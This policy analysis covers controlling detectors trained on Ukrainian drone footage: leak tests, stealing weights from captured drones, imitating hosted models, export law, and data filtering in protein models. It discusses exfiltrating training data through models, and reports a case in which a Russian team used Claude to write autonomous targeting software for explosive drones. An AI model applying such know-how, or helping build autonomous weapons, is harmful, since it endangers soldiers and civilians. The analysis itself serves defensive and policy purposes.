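Leak tests are the easiest to add. *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes using membership inference to measure leaks from models trained on satellite and aerial images. This is probably the closest recent work to battlefield footage. Membership inference is a sensible starting point, because an attacker who cannot tell that a frame was in the training data probably cannot reconstruct it. But this assumes an honest developer, because a test of the model's answers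 can miss deliberately hidden records. The results from Smith and colleagues also suggest that a tester who uses a standard attack may mistake its failure for privacy, so testers should adapt the attack to the model, as a real attacker would.

Limiting a model's size caps how much data it can carry out, however skilled the attacker is. Amit and colleagues found that the amount a model could hide depended on its design as well as its number of weights. It is still worth agreeing on a size in advance. Li and colleagues point out that widely used image models often exceed 500 megabytes, so a large file would not look suspicious by itself. But if the developer has said that the detector will have 10 million weights, a 500-megabyte file needs an explanation.

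Song and colleagues showed that an attacker who writes the training code can get records out through the trained model, even when the data holder runs the training and the attacker never sees the data or watches the process. Amit and colleagues consider reviewing the code the most effective prevention, but it takes time and expertise, and a developer can disguise what a program does. A stricter rule would let developers choose only the model's design and settings, while the data holder trains it with its own program. This would frustrate companies whose main advantage is a better way of training.

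As a compromise, Li and colleagues suggest that the data holder check what the program trains the model to do, continue the training for a while itself, and raise an alarm if some weights hardly change. Since the 2026 results, the data holder can no longer rely on the extra training to erase hidden images, but its review of the program could still catch an attack.

Every attack is harder if the data holder keeps the weights and releases only the model's answers. Song and colleagues recovered 17 faces from answers alone, but they did so one bit at a time, so a limit on the number of queries would have slowed them down considerably. Park and Kang also needed only answers, but their attack used the many low-confidence boxes that a detector normally discards, so a server that returned only the final boxes would probably leak less. A drone that works offline has to carry the weights. The safest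 choice for it is probably a small detector trained with the data holder's own program, provided that the most revealing frames never enter the training set.

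## Who controls the model after training

A sandbox controls a model only until the egress review releases it. A detector that runs on a drone has to leave the sandbox to be useful, and from then on the data holder depends on other people and on equipment it does not own. Britain and Ukraine are likely to release many such models. LB.ua reports that one priority for British companies on Avengers Labs is software for swarms of drones that work together and find threats and targets by themselves. Each drone would probably carry its own copy of a model.

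### Where the weights go

If a British company trains a 40-megabyte detector on Ukrainian frames, it will keep a copy to improve later and send another to a drone manufacturer, whose engineers might load it onto 5,000 drones. Two armies fly most of these drones, and their technicians keep spare copies of the detector for repairs. A third country buys 500, and some drones crash behind Russian lines. Because the thousands of copies are identical, an enemy that obtains any one of them has the whole detector.

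Most weapons are much harder to copy than a trained model. Shortly before the Avengers Labs deal, Britain allowed the missile manufacturer MBDA to release classified information on British components of the SCALP missile so that Ukraine could set up assembly lines, according to the UK government. A thief would still need a factory to use that information, but would need only a suitable computer to run a model after stealing its weights and design.

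The data holder can try to keep control in several ways:

| Control | What enforcement needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Evidence of a breach, and a court or government willing to act | People who have a copy but never signed the licence |
| Export licensing | Exporters who apply, and officials who recognise the file as a controlled item | A file small enough to email in secret |
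| Limits on resale | A buyer's government that keeps its word, and inspections | Stolen or captured drones |
| Encryption tied to a device | A chip that keeps its key secret from whoever holds it | Physical attacks on the chip |
| Hosting on the data holder's servers | A reliable connection and a limit on queries | Jamming; imitation of the model |

### Why a drone cannot rely on a server

Hosting the model gives the data holder the most control, because it can suspend a user or withdraw the model. Hosting works well for a biologist who can wait a minute for an answer, or for a headquarters that already receives drone video.

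A drone loses access to a remotely hosted model as soon as the enemy jams its radio link. Auterion, which makes kits that turn manually flown drones into autonomous ones, claims its drones resist jamming and can hit moving targets from up to a kilometre away, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Simmons Sitrep* (2025). At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that kilometre in 36 seconds. If jamming lasts that long, a hosted model is useless for the whole approach, while an onboard model keeps working. Even on a good connection, the drone flies another 14 metres during a half-second delay.

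Some drones in Ukraine trail an optical fibre back to the operator, and radio jamming does not affect it. With such a link, the model could run on the operator's computer, so a crashed drone would contain no weights. This solves only part of the problem, because the fibre limits how far the drone can fly and the operator's computer is still near the front.

Every answer from a hosted model also reveals something about the model. Two exact probabilities would be enough to work out both weights of the two-pixel detector from the start of this reference. A real detector has far too many weights for that, but an attacker doesn't need the same weights. They can use the hosted detector to label their own footage, then train a second model to give the same answers. This would be useful to Russia, which has plenty of footage, because labels are expensive to produce.

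Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz reported in 2019 that they had imitated a commercial image-analysis service reasonably well for as little as $30. A battlefield detector might be harder to imitate, particularly if its server admits only vetted users, limits their queries and returns bounding boxes without confidence scores. The UK government lists this kind of indirect extraction as a problem that its research programme on secure AI infrastructure may study.

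### What a crashed drone gives away

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the parts inside the V2U, a Russian attack drone designed to find targets by itself. It reported that the drone's computer was a Chinese product built around a small Nvidia module. Such details help investigators trace suppliers, but they do not show whether anyone could read the model stored on the computer. That depends mainly on whether the manufacturer encrypted the storage. If it did not, a technician can probably copy the weights much as they would copy files from a laptop.

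Russia could put a captured Ukrainian detector into its own drones. A model trained to find Russian vehicles would first need some examples of Ukrainian ones, but perhaps not many, since both armies use T-72 tanks. The detector might be more valuable for learning how to hide. Russia could run the model on its own computers and test as many camouflage patterns as it wanted, with nobody watching. A Shahed detector would be of little use to Russia as a weapon, but it would help its engineers disguise the Shahed.

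Ukraine can reduce the damage from a captured model by replacing its models often, so that the captured copy is soon out of date. This works less well if each new version is trained mostly on the same frames, because it will probably miss some of the same things as the old one.

### Locking a model to one drone

A manufacturer can encrypt the weights and store the key inside the drone's chip, which decrypts them only for its own use. A copy of the file is then unusable on another computer. The British research programme may explore similar ways to prevent unauthorised copying of weights, which it calls digital rights management.

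That programme is about data centres, where guards and locked doors can protect the machines. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone has both the encrypted file and the key, with unlimited time to work on them. TEE.fail showed that physical access can be enough to extract keys from server processors, although the same attack may not work on a drone's chips.

A safer design would load the key just before launch and hold it only in memory that goes blank without power. A crash that cut the power would erase the key, but a drone that came down with its battery connected would still hold it. A brief power failure in flight would also leave the drone unable to recognise anything. The owner cannot count on sending a command to erase the key, because jamming would block that too.

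Device encryption does not restrain a developer who keeps an unencrypted original. The data holder could prevent this by encrypting the model inside the sandbox, separately for each drone, so that nobody outside receives a readable file. The data holder would need a public key for every drone's chip, which is a number anyone can use to encrypt a file so that only that chip can decrypt it. Replacing a broken chip would require a new file from the data holder. The developer could no longer examine its own model after release, and many companies would object to that.

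Britain and Ukraine could prepare for such a scheme through one of their pilot projects, which explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots. Designers can build secure key storage into a new chip more easily than they can add it to one already on the market.

### Licences and limits on resale

Without technical protection, the data holder relies on a licence, which binds the company that signed it but not anyone who steals the model or finds it online. To act against the company, Ukraine would first have to discover the breach, and the outside of a drone does not show whose model it carries. Developers could give each buyer a slightly different version of the model, which would help trace a leaked copy unless someone had altered it.

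Limits on resale also bind the buyer. For transfers of classified technical data, the United States requires a "nontransfer and use certificate" signed by the applicant, the foreign recipient, the final user and the foreign government, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The foreign government's signature is useful because a company can close down, while a government that wants more weapons has a reason to keep its word. Compliance is harder to check for a 40-megabyte file than for 500 drones in a warehouse, because inspectors cannot count the file's copies.

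### What the UK–Ukraine declaration settles

The UK government's text of the August declaration does not settle who owns trained models. The two countries promise to respect "the sovereignty of each Party's assets and data", but they define neither term. The footage is plainly Ukraine's, but a detector trained on it could count as Ukraine's asset because it comes from Ukrainian data, or as Britain's because a British company built it. The two countries also expect to have "co-developed models" but do not state who would own them.

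The proposal promises "trusted safeguards" for intellectual property and export controls that follow national legislation. Each country therefore applies its own law, and the two countries' laws may differ on who owns a model or who may sell it. The proposal also plans to extend the partnership's outputs to trusted allies by mutual agreement, but it sets no penalty for a government that shares a model without the other's consent.

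None of these promises is legally binding. However, the two governments also announced further arrangements "within the next few months", which could sensibly settle who owns the weights, who may receive them and what happens to them when a project ends.

### British export rules

A British company that wants to export its detector must check whether the detector is on a control list. Anything listed needs a licence from the Export Control Joint Unit, according to the UK government's *Consolidated list of strategic military and dual-use items that require export authorisation* (2013), a web page that officials keep up to date. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), the edition of 16 December, does not mention weights in its entries on military software and technology, so exporters and officials have to apply older definitions to them.

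The list defines software as one or more programmes, meaning sequences of instructions that a computer can carry out. Weights are numbers, so on a strict reading they become software only when someone packages them with the programme that uses them. They fit better under technology, which the list defines as information necessary for developing, producing or using goods or software. Its examples of information include "models", "algorithms" and "tables". The drafters probably meant engineering models, since the word appears beside blueprints and diagrams, but the examples are not meant to be complete.

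For most military detectors, it hardly matters whether the weights count as software or technology, because both are controlled. Entry ML21 covers software specially designed or modified for military use, and software that lets ordinary equipment perform the functions of listed military equipment. The second category would include a detector that turns a hobby drone into a weapon. Entry ML22 covers technology "required" for developing, producing or operating anything on the military list. "Required" refers only to the part that is peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, which in a tank detector is arguably the weights.

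Models with civilian uses are harder to classify. For example, the maker of the buried-cable sensor could argue that a version for airports is not designed for military use, even though that version and the one for military bases were trained on data from the same war.

An unlisted product can still need a licence because of what the buyer intends to do with it. According to Global Sanctions, British end-use controls apply to any item intended for a programme to build weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An unlisted model that designs viruses could fall under the first control, but somebody would have to know or suspect what the buyer was planning.

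Britain is making exports to its closest allies easier. In April 2026 it extended an open general licence to cover goods, software and technology for any Australian, American or British armed forces, including when they are deployed (Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/10* (2026)). Exporters using this licence don't have to apply for each export, which saves them time but gives officials less opportunity to examine a particular model before it is exported.

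Courts can punish companies and people who ignore the rules. A 2026 notice in the UK government's *Notices to exporters* records that a company director went to prison for an illegal export. The threat of prison probably deters many company directors, but it has much less effect on a foreign agent who has already left the country with the file.

### American export rules

The US Munitions List sets out what the International Traffic in Arms Regulations control. According to the eCFR, as of July 2026 its aircraft category covers armed drones, fire control computers, flight control systems that let drones fly as a swarm and coordinate their targeting, and technical data directly related to any of these. As in Britain, the entries do not mention model weights, and the regulations' definition of technical data, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, excludes software. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled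 Defense Technologies* (2026) calls it a complex question whether algorithms, training data and weights count as technical data, because the government wrote the rules with missiles and schematics in mind.

One entry on the Munitions List covers any part or system in the aircraft category that "is being developed using classified information". If a company trained a drone's targeting system on the Pentagon's classified data, the system would probably fall under this entry, however ordinary its design. The List thus has something close to a rule that restricts products because they were built with restricted data, rather than because of what they do.

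US export controls can also apply to technology after it passes through a friendly country. An exemption lets more than 700 approved British and Australian organisations receive many American defence items without individual licences. According to DLA Piper (2026), anything they make from technical data obtained this way is still subject to US re-export rules. A British manufacturer that used such data in its drone might therefore need permission from the US, British and Ukrainian governments before selling the drone to a fourth country.

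The regulations also cover some of the know-how that sandboxes cannot contain. Giving controlled technical data to a foreigner counts as a defence service, whether it happens in the United States or abroad. An American engineer who explains a controlled targeting system to a foreign manufacturer could break the law without sending any files, although a conversation is much harder to prove than a physical shipment.

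For non-military AI, the United States tried to control the export of model weights and then dropped the effort. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). Regulators told cloud companies that helping certain foreign customers train a controlled model created a substantial risk of unlicensed export, because the weights' "digital nature" makes them easy to move (Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*).

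The rule would not have applied to a small detector. It excluded models whose weights are openly available and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding. If training takes 100 billion operations per frame, 100 passes over Ukraine's 5 million frames would take 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, one two-millionth of the threshold.

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in a new one released on 16 November 2026. The new rule covers chips, requiring a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access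 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. A single chip performing 100 trillion operations a second could train the small detector in about six days, so controls on computing power cannot replace controls on its weights.

Export law does not clearly cover hosted models. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. By that reasoning, a provider that returns only a model's answers does not export the model. The November rule departs from this advice for large amounts of computing power, but the department's authority to do so is disputed. For a weapons detector, the military rules on defence services might apply instead.

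American enforcement can be expensive for companies, but it often comes late. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, sold to a customer that turned out to be an alias of a Chinese military university. Cadence pleaded guilty and faced combined penalties of $140 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), but by then the customer had already received the software.

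### When a model counts as data

The NIH avoids some of these problems of definition by treating certain trained models like the data they were trained on. Its notice of 28 March 2025, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, covers human genomic data and associated records that only approved users may obtain. These users already sign an agreement not to pass on the data or any "data derivatives" without written permission. Under the notice, generative models trained on the data, including their weights, also count as data derivatives.

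The NIH reasons that a model may disclose its training data, so sharing the model risks sharing the records. Approved users may still train generative models if the NIH has approved that use. They may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and must give it up when the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project. The notice also forbids them to enter the data into public AI tools, since this would give the records to whoever runs the tool.

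These terms are stricter than anything published about Avengers Labs, and they make research harder. Another laboratory cannot test a published model without its own approval, and a hospital that finds the model useful cannot keep using it after the project ends. The NIH describes the terms as temporary, and in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (May 2025) it asked for ways to limit leaks while still encouraging innovation.

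In December the agency proposed a broader policy on controlled data (NIH (2025)). AMIA, an association of medical informatics specialists, asked it to judge risk case by case instead of restricting whole types of data. AMIA was commenting on that proposal, but its objection also applies to the notice about models, which treats a model that has passed every leak test the same as one that reproduces patients' genomes. But passing those tests proves little, and a simple ban is easier to follow than a judgement about each model.

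The ban is also hard to verify. The NIH would have to trust laboratories to delete files that are easy to copy, as UK Biobank does with its downloaded data. A similar rule at Avengers Labs would have to count every army that flies the drones as an approved user, and a drone crash in enemy territory would break the rule by exposing the model to unapproved users.

The NIH's terms are meant to protect the people whose genomes are in the data, and they apply regardless of how dangerous a model is. They restrict the sharing of even a harmless generative model trained on these genomes, but the notice does not apply to a dangerous model trained on virus data from another source, because no volunteer's records are at risk.

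## Whether withholding the database withholds the capability

Guarding a trained model achieves little if an adversary can train an equally good one on other data. A data holder that restricts a dataset to contain a capability therefore assumes that the data are necessary, so a developer without them ends up with a clearly worse model. It also assumes that the data are scarce, so nobody can get much the same benefit from substitute data from another source. Bloomfield and colleagues rely on the first assumption when they call the type of training data "intimately tied" to what a model can eventually do.

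A capability may require data that is easy to get elsewhere. A tank detector needs pictures of tanks, but banning downloads of one army's pictures achieves little if thousands of other tank pictures are online.

### A drone team that scraped its footage

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described a Russia-based team that had trained targeting software without access to any official database. According to Anthropic, the team used its AI model, Claude, to write software for a swarm of explosive drones meant to choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team trained an image classifier on scraped Ukrainian combat footage, which it sorted into "enemy" and "friendly", and set the software to spare Russian systems.

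The team needed few resources to get this far. Anthropic believes it was a small group of freelancers who did both civilian and military work, not part of the Russian state. They started the project in mid-May and rented a graphics processor for the training. They claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry, among others, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic has since banned their accounts, but a ban does not remove the footage or the classifier from their computers.

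Anthropic does not say where the footage came from. In CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone*, John Heckman, a doctoral researcher at Brock University, suggests it may have come from soldiers' Telegram channels, compilations of drone strikes, or the archives of journalists and researchers, but he stresses that nobody outside knows. If the team took public clips, no rule at Avengers Labs could have stopped it. If it found footage leaked from a military system, the case supports stricter controls.

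It is also unclear whether the classifier worked well. Anthropic does not give the number of images or the rate of false alarms or missed targets. It describes simulations and tests on real circuit boards, but no flight by a finished drone. It also rates the maturity of the team's systems on a standard engineering scale, but that scale tracks a project's progress and doesn't measure how often its software recognises a tank. Public clips probably make a poor training set in one respect, because people tend to post successful strikes filmed in good light. A model trained on them would have few examples of empty fields or foggy mornings, and might raise many false alarms in both.

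The case therefore shows that outsiders can get enough footage to train a model, but not that their model can match one trained on Avengers Labs.

### Other collections of combat footage

Developers in friendly countries can already buy a substitute. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine to its library, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The labels cover aircraft, types of vehicle and activity on the ground. Peter Kant, the company's chief executive, said the collection was "ready and available now" to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. He did not disclose the sources of the footage, so it is unclear whether Ukraine's government has any say in who buys it.

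If the company labelled only one frame per minute of footage, it would have 30 million labelled frames, six times as many as Avengers Labs. DefenseScoop doesn't report how many frames are labelled, and hours of video are a poor guide to quality, since a drone may spend most of a flight over empty fields. But an American company that wants to avoid Ukraine's terms, including the free licence for the Ukrainian army, now has another possible source of data.

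A third large collection belongs to OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, according to ThePrint's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*. Heckman puts its archive at well over 2 million hours. OCHI's footage is not public, but a spy could target it as well as the ministry's platform.

Russia also collects battlefield data for AI, UNIAN reports, citing the New York Times, so it has less need to steal Ukraine's. Nobody outside Russia knows how it manages the data or whether it shares them with Iran, China or North Korea. Russia's footage may suit its own weapons better than Ukraine's would, because Russian drones mostly film the Ukrainian vehicles that a Russian detector has to find, whereas the tanks in Ukraine's database are mostly Russian. Ukrainian footage could still help Russia train a weapon to recognize Russian vehicles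 and avoid attacking them.

Russia also seems to have the basic capability already. The V2U, the attack drone whose parts Ukrainian intelligence described, lacks the components an operator would need to control it, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat, and that it kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties. Those casualties could mean that the software recognises targets badly, or that its users do not much care about hitting civilians. If the software is bad, better data might still help Russia a lot.

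Raw footage also needs labels, which are expensive for a start-up but affordable for a state. At 30 seconds per frame, labeling 5 million frames would take about 42,000 hours. A hundred people working full time could finish in about ten weeks.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims that private companies would find it "virtually impossible" to build a dataset of comparable scale and quality. The ministry has an interest in promoting its platform, and Enabled Intelligence's library casts doubt on the claim about scale. The claim about quality may well be true, because the ministry receives new footage from the front every day and can choose frames that matter in combat. UNIAN also reports that Western makers of autonomous weapons are short of training data. But the ministry's claim covers only private companies. The Russian army may have plenty of combat footage even if Western start-ups don't,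 in which case restricting access mainly holds back Ukraine's friends.

### Engineering skill as a barrier

A developer with good footage still has to use it to build a working weapon. This used to require scarce engineers, but AI models are starting to do some of the work. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said models were much worse at improving drone or missile software a year earlier.

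Anthropic tested this in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) by asking AI models to write software that steers a simulated drone into a vehicle. The best performer, Claude Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches and a moving one on 47%. When the vehicle's colour blended into the background, the rate fell to 8%. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or drove among decoys. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, hit its target on 1.6% of all launches.

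The failures with dull and camouflaged vehicles suggest that real combat footage might help most with such targets, but the test is only indirect evidence of this. Someone had already marked the vehicle in the first camera frame, so the software had to follow a target but not find one. The simulation also left out the materials and factories that a weapons maker needs. As AI takes over more of the programming, getting good data could become a larger part of the remaining difficulty, which would strengthen the case for restricting access to it. But the same tools could also make substitute data cheaper to collect and label.

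### What biological models lose without viral data

Biologists have tested more directly whether data are necessary by training the same model with and without them. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill gaps in protein sequences, much as a language model fills gaps in text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on a large public collection of proteins and others on the same collection without the viral ones.

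One test had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data lowered the largest model's average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements, but hardly changed its performance on 186 non-viral sets. The omission therefore removed some of the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

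Leaving viral proteins out of the training data hurt larger models more. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full collection but by only 0.071 without viral proteins, so in this experiment more weights did not make up for the missing data. The two smallest models also became somewhat worse at filling gaps in viral proteins, but Maiwald and colleagues found a clear loss in predicting mutations only at 650 million weights and above.

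The average loss combines very different results for different virus families. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by less than 0.02 for two other families. Retroviruses made up only six of the 31 sets but accounted for about half of the total loss. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. Withholding data on every family would therefore restrict a lot of research, although this experiment detected a benefit for only one family.

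Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used only one model design, which is relatively weak on viruses to begin with. Their tests measure a model's performance on viral proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how such scores relate to the risk of misuse.

### How long the loss lasts

Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of the filtered models' lost performance by training the models further on the missing proteins. This took less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

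Researchers found similar results with Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) report in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that further training raised the model's average correlation on mutations in human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Some of the ability had also survived the filtering, since they obtained predictions of similar quality from the original model's internal calculations.

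A correlation of 0.164 is still low, accounting for less than 3% of the variation in the measured rankings. Wei and colleagues consider the model's current abilities too limited to exploit easily. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also improved Evo 2 with further training. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed if its developers had kept the viruses in its training data. It is therefore unclear from these gains how much of the lost performance the further training restored.

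Filtering has a similar effect on language models that work with ordinary text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested it on a model with 6.9 billion weights. Filtering made the model worse at answering potentially dangerous questions, and undoing it took far more training than undoing safeguards that developers add at the end of training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this retraining would still cost less than $100 if the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to use it.

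The case for a sandbox depends on that condition. The low costs cover computing time but not finding or preparing the data, which Maiwald and colleagues left out because most of the relevant protein data are public. The experiments therefore support the earlier objection that filtering one model does little good while the data stay online. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering in that situation slows or deters attackers but does not block them. If the filtered data had been locked away, an attacker would have had to steal them, repeat the laboratory work or find a substitute.

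Substitute data seem to work only if they are closely related to the missing data. Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on some species of virus quickly learned to handle another species in the same genus, the next broader group. It did much worse on a genus it had not seen. In one case the model's uncertainty fell by about 20%, and in another it did not improve significantly. Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving out certain viral families mostly affected performance on those families. They regard this as encouraging for controls on data access.

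A committee that assigns Biosecurity Data Levels would therefore achieve little by restricting data on one dangerous virus while data on its close relatives stay public. Restricting the relatives too would protect more, but it would also affect many more laboratories. The experiments are also limited as evidence for such a committee because they removed gene and protein sequences, whereas the proposed controls are strictest for new measurements of what dangerous viruses do. Those measurements could be harder to replace, or could add less than their supporters expect.

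### Why differential privacy does not hide a capability

Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, helps protect individual records but is designed to preserve what many records have in common. A detector's capability consists of recognizing those common patterns, so a data holder can't rely on the added noise to withhold it.

Suppose 50,000 training frames show tanks and the data holder trains a detector with differential privacy at an ε of 1. The detector would find tanks equally well without any one frame, because it has 49,999 others. To hide what tanks look like, the privacy guarantee would have to cover all 50,000 frames at once, but the ε for the whole group is 50,000, which is far too large to hide anything.

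The data holder could instead demand an ε of 1 for the whole group, or 0.00002 per frame. That would require so much noise that the detector would learn almost nothing about tanks, and an honest company would have no reason to use the sandbox.

The experiment by Wei and colleagues also shows that withholding a species' records does not necessarily withhold the capability. Their model became better at handling species that were absent from the extra training data. It learned about them from data on related species.

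Differential privacy may still weaken a capability that depends on very few records, such as ten frames of a new radar or a small set of measurements on dangerous virus variants. But the noise it adds affects a vaccine developer as much as a weapons developer, so differential privacy cannot replace a decision about who may have the model.

### Delay against wider access

An imperfect control may still be worth having if it makes a dangerous capability slower or more expensive to obtain. This may stop lone attackers, as Pannu argued for pathogen data, and a year's delay could give defenders time to develop a vaccine or other countermeasure. On the battlefield, even a three-month delay could matter, because an older detector may miss the newest camouflage.

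The main counterargument is that a sandbox also spreads capability, because it lets outsiders build models they could not have built before. If the ministry had kept its footage to itself, only its own teams could have trained on it. With the sandbox, as many as 42 Ukrainian and British companies may soon train on it too. Each may end up with a detector and engineers who know how to build another.

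More holders also mean more opportunities for theft. If each of the 42 companies had an independent 2% chance per year of losing its model to a spy, the chance of at least one loss in a given year would be about 57%. The 2% is an assumption, but Russian spies are clearly interested. In a separate case from the same report, hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. They then spent several days working out how the vision system was built. Anthropic does not say whether the kit included trained weights. A sandbox would not have prevented the theft, because the hackers went after the finished product.

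A sandbox can limit proliferation or add to it, depending on what the data holder would do without one. Biologists usually publish their data, so moving new measurements of dangerous viruses into a sandbox reduces the number of people who can train models on them. Opening a sandbox for military footage has the opposite effect, because armies usually keep that footage secret and the sandbox lets more people train on it.

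Ukraine may reasonably accept this, because it wants its allies to build better weapons and its main enemy already has its own footage and probably its own autonomous drones. For Ukraine, the sandbox is mainly a way to share a capability while protecting the secrets in the records. The argument that withholding data delays proliferation is stronger for new pathogen data, provided that the data are hard to replace and the data holder also controls the resulting models. If the holder lets every approved laboratory keep a copy of the model weights, a single leak could undo much of the delay.

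### The comparison that would settle it

A data holder could measure what it is withholding by training the same model three times. The first version would use only general data, the second would add the best substitute data, and the third would add the restricted data instead. The share of the capability that the restriction withholds is then

(restricted score − substitute score) / (restricted score − general score)

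The table shows two invented results for a tank detector. The percentages in the first three rows show the share of tanks it finds at the same false-alarm rate.

| Training data | If the database matters | If it hardly matters |
|---|---|---|
| General images only | 30% | 30% |
| General images and substitute footage | 45% | 66% |
| General images and the restricted database | 70% | 70% |
| Share of the capability withheld | 63% | 10% |

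The result would depend heavily on how hard the testers looked for substitutes. Almost any database would seem irreplaceable if they compared it with only a few hundred clips from Telegram. A fairer test would give a competent team several months and a realistic budget to collect and label footage, as a hostile state would. The testers should also judge every version on recent frames from outside the training collections, and report results for each type of target separately. Public footage might be good enough for tanks but useless for a rare air defence system, in which case the data holder could restrict the rare frames and worry less about the others.

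Evaluators should then repeat the comparison with more substitute data. If twice as much public footage closes the gap, the restriction only delays developers for as long as it takes to collect that footage.

No one appears to have published such a comparison for Avengers Labs. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence is well placed to run one, since it has the restricted frames and can gather public footage. It could keep the detailed scores secret and publish only the share withheld.

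In the closest existing result, Maiwald and colleagues gave their largest filtered model further training on permitted, non-viral data, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This left 37% of the gap to the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 67% on another. But the unfiltered model also improved when it received the same extra training, and measured against that better model, about 55% of the gap remained on the first set. For this model, the permitted data made up for a good part of what the missing data had taught, but far from all of it.

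A data holder would need to repeat the test as public data accumulate and models improve. If the share of the capability withheld fell to a few percent, the data holder could no longer justify the sandbox as a way to keep the capability from spreading, though it might still be worth running to protect soldiers' positions or patients' identities.
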